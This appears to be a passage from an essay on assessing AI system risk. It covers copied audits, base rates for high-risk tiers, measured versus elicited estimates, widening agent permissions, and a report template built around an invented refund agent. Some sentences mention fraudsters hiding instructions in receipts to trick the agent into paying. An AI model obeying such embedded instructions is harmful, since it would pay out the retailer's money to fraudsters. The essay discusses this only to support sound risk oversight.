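The accountants' association AICPA has warned that some firms that do SOC 2 audits rely too heavily on outside software and produce the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance under which such audits don't meet professional standards. A reviewer who suspects the problem will often compare about five of a firm's audits, because a copied report can look good on its own.

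A large retailer could do something similar with its vendors' reports. If the reports on a refund agent and a payroll program list identical risks, the retailer should ask both auditors what they tested. The same check will be useful for AI certificates such as AIUC-1.

### High tiers and elicited numbers

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a high tier as proof that a system is dangerous. Even when a tier works well, it can be weak evidence of danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which will cause serious harm, and its rule puts 200 systems in the high tier, including 16 of the harmful ones. The other 184 systems in that tier will not cause serious harm.

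| | Systems | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Other tiers | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

A high-tier system is 16 times as likely to be harmful as one in the other tiers, so the rule is very useful for deciding what to review. But a company that banned all 200 high-tier systems would lose 184 harmless ones (92%) to stop 16 harmful ones.

Banning a high-tier system can increase harm if the alternative is worse. Suppose the refund agent makes 20 wrongful payments a year through ordinary error, while the clerks it replaced wrongly paid one in every 1,000 requests. If the retailer goes back to clerks because the agent is in the high tier, it can expect 200 wrongful payments a year. Treating the tier as a verdict also gives teams a reason to understate how powerful their systems are, which makes the tiers less useful.

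Treating an elicited number as a measured one causes a similar confusion. The retailer's specialists' best guess was that fraudsters would obtain eight refunds a year, with a 90% range of about 2 to 38. Suppose an audit the following year finds 15. A manager who puts both numbers on one chart will conclude that fraud has almost doubled, and may blame the latest version of the agent. But 15 is well within the specialists' range, so fraud might have stayed the same or even fallen.

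Collecting more opinions doesn't have the same effect as collecting more data. If the retailer audits four times as many payments, the uncertainty from random sampling falls by about half. If it asks 20 specialists instead of five, their average may become more stable, but any mistake they share will remain. For example, they might all have learned about fraud from shops with human clerks and never have seen anyone hide instructions in a receipt.

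Measured and elicited estimates also need different follow-up. An error in a measured estimate usually comes from the sample or from the person who counted, so someone should check those. With an elicited estimate, it is more useful to ask the experts what they pictured and which step they were least sure about. If a report gives only "8 a year", readers can't tell which follow-up it needs.

### Tiers that go out of date

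A tier that was right when it was assigned can be wrong a month later. Dutta and Moharir call one cause "agentic authority drift", a change in what an agent can do or has permission to do. The language model and code may stay the same while someone adds a tool that can change records, gives the agent a password with wider access, lets it remember earlier conversations, or removes an approval step. These changes are often spread across several settings and teams, so nobody sees their combined effect.

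Suppose the refund agent can at first only recommend refunds. In March the retailer lets it pay refunds of up to $50, in May it raises the limit to $500, and in July it gives the agent access to customers' saved addresses. Each change seems small to the person who approves it. If the retailer reviews tiers every January, the agent spends most of the year in a tier chosen for an agent that had no access to money.

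If there is a 10% chance each month of a change that would alter an agent's tier, the chance that the original tier still applies is roughly 73% after three months and 28% after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). An annual review, which may suit a bridge, is therefore too slow for software that changes every month.

MCAS had the same problem during development. According to the House committee's report, Boeing made the function more powerful after flight tests, raising the most it could move the aircraft's stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA staff responsible for certifying the aircraft did not know about the change. A reviewer who knew only the earlier design would have underestimated what a failure could do.

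New users can change the risk without any change to the agent. If the retailer opens a second website and requests rise from 200,000 to 600,000 a year, the expected number of ordinary errors triples, but a score that depends on the agent's permissions stays the same. The error rate could also change if the new customers write in another language or send different kinds of receipt. The risk changes much more when an agent that was available only to staff is opened to strangers, because some of them will try to cheat it.

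Software can catch some of this by comparing an agent's declared tools and permissions before each release, as AgentRiskBOM does. The retailer would also need to monitor the number of requests, their countries of origin and the types of user, which are not part of the agent's design. It could require a new review when any of these passes a set limit, and use the annual review to look for changes nobody thought to list.

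### A form of words for reports

Most of these mistakes would be harder to make if every statement about risk came with a few basic facts. A report can use the following form:

- **What was assessed:** the object, its version and the conditions of use.
- **Kind of claim:** a tier, a measured estimate, an elicited estimate or a certificate, with the name of whoever issued it.
- **Evidence:** what someone examined, counted or judged.
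- **Uncertainty:** the range and confidence, if there are any, and the main ways the claim could be wrong.
- **What would reopen it:** changes or results that require a new assessment, and an end date.

The first line of PIP's certificate would have read "PIP's quality management system", and the evidence listed would have been visits and documents, so a surgeon could have seen that nobody had tested an implant. The uncertainty listed for MCAS would have included whether pilots respond in time when several warnings sound at once.

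The refund agent's tier, two estimates and certificate need separate entries because they concern different things. This invented example assumes that the retailer has audited 32,000 requests and that body B has assessed the payment limit. All four entries concern version 3.1.

| | Tier | Ordinary errors | Fraud | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was assessed | The agent's tools and permissions | Refunds at this retailer, at 200,000 requests a year | Attempts to trick the agent into paying | The software that sends the money |
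| Kind of claim | Tier: high, assigned by the retailer | Measured estimate: at most 20 wrongful payments a year | Elicited estimate: about 8 wrongful payments a year | Certificate from body B: never pays more than $500 on a request |
| Evidence | A written rule: any agent that can pay without approval is high | No wrongful payments in 32,000 random requests; the checker caught all 50 planted errors | The judgement of the retailer's fraud specialists | An exhaustive test, and a search for other ways to pay |
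| Uncertainty | Another scorer might read the rule differently; no failure rate | 95% confidence, if future requests resemble the sample | 90% range of about 2 to 38; about a 17% chance of exceeding 20 | The search may have missed a way to pay; a payment under $500 can still be wrongful |
| What would reopen it | A new tool, a new permission or a higher limit | Three wrongful payments in a monthly audit, a new language model, or more than 200,000 requests a year | A successful new trick, or more than 800 attempts a year | Any change to the payment software, or 12 months |

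The table shows that the agent meets its target for ordinary errors but that the retailer hasn't yet shown the same for fraud. A single rating would have hidden this difference.

Senior managers may not want to read four entries for every agent. A shorter version can leave out the details as long as it shows what kind of claim each one is: "High tier. Ordinary errors within target (measured). Fraud target not yet shown (expert judgement). $500 limit certified by body B; nothing else certified." The retailer should also name someone to check each month whether any of the reasons for reopening an assessment, listed in the last row of the table, has occurred.
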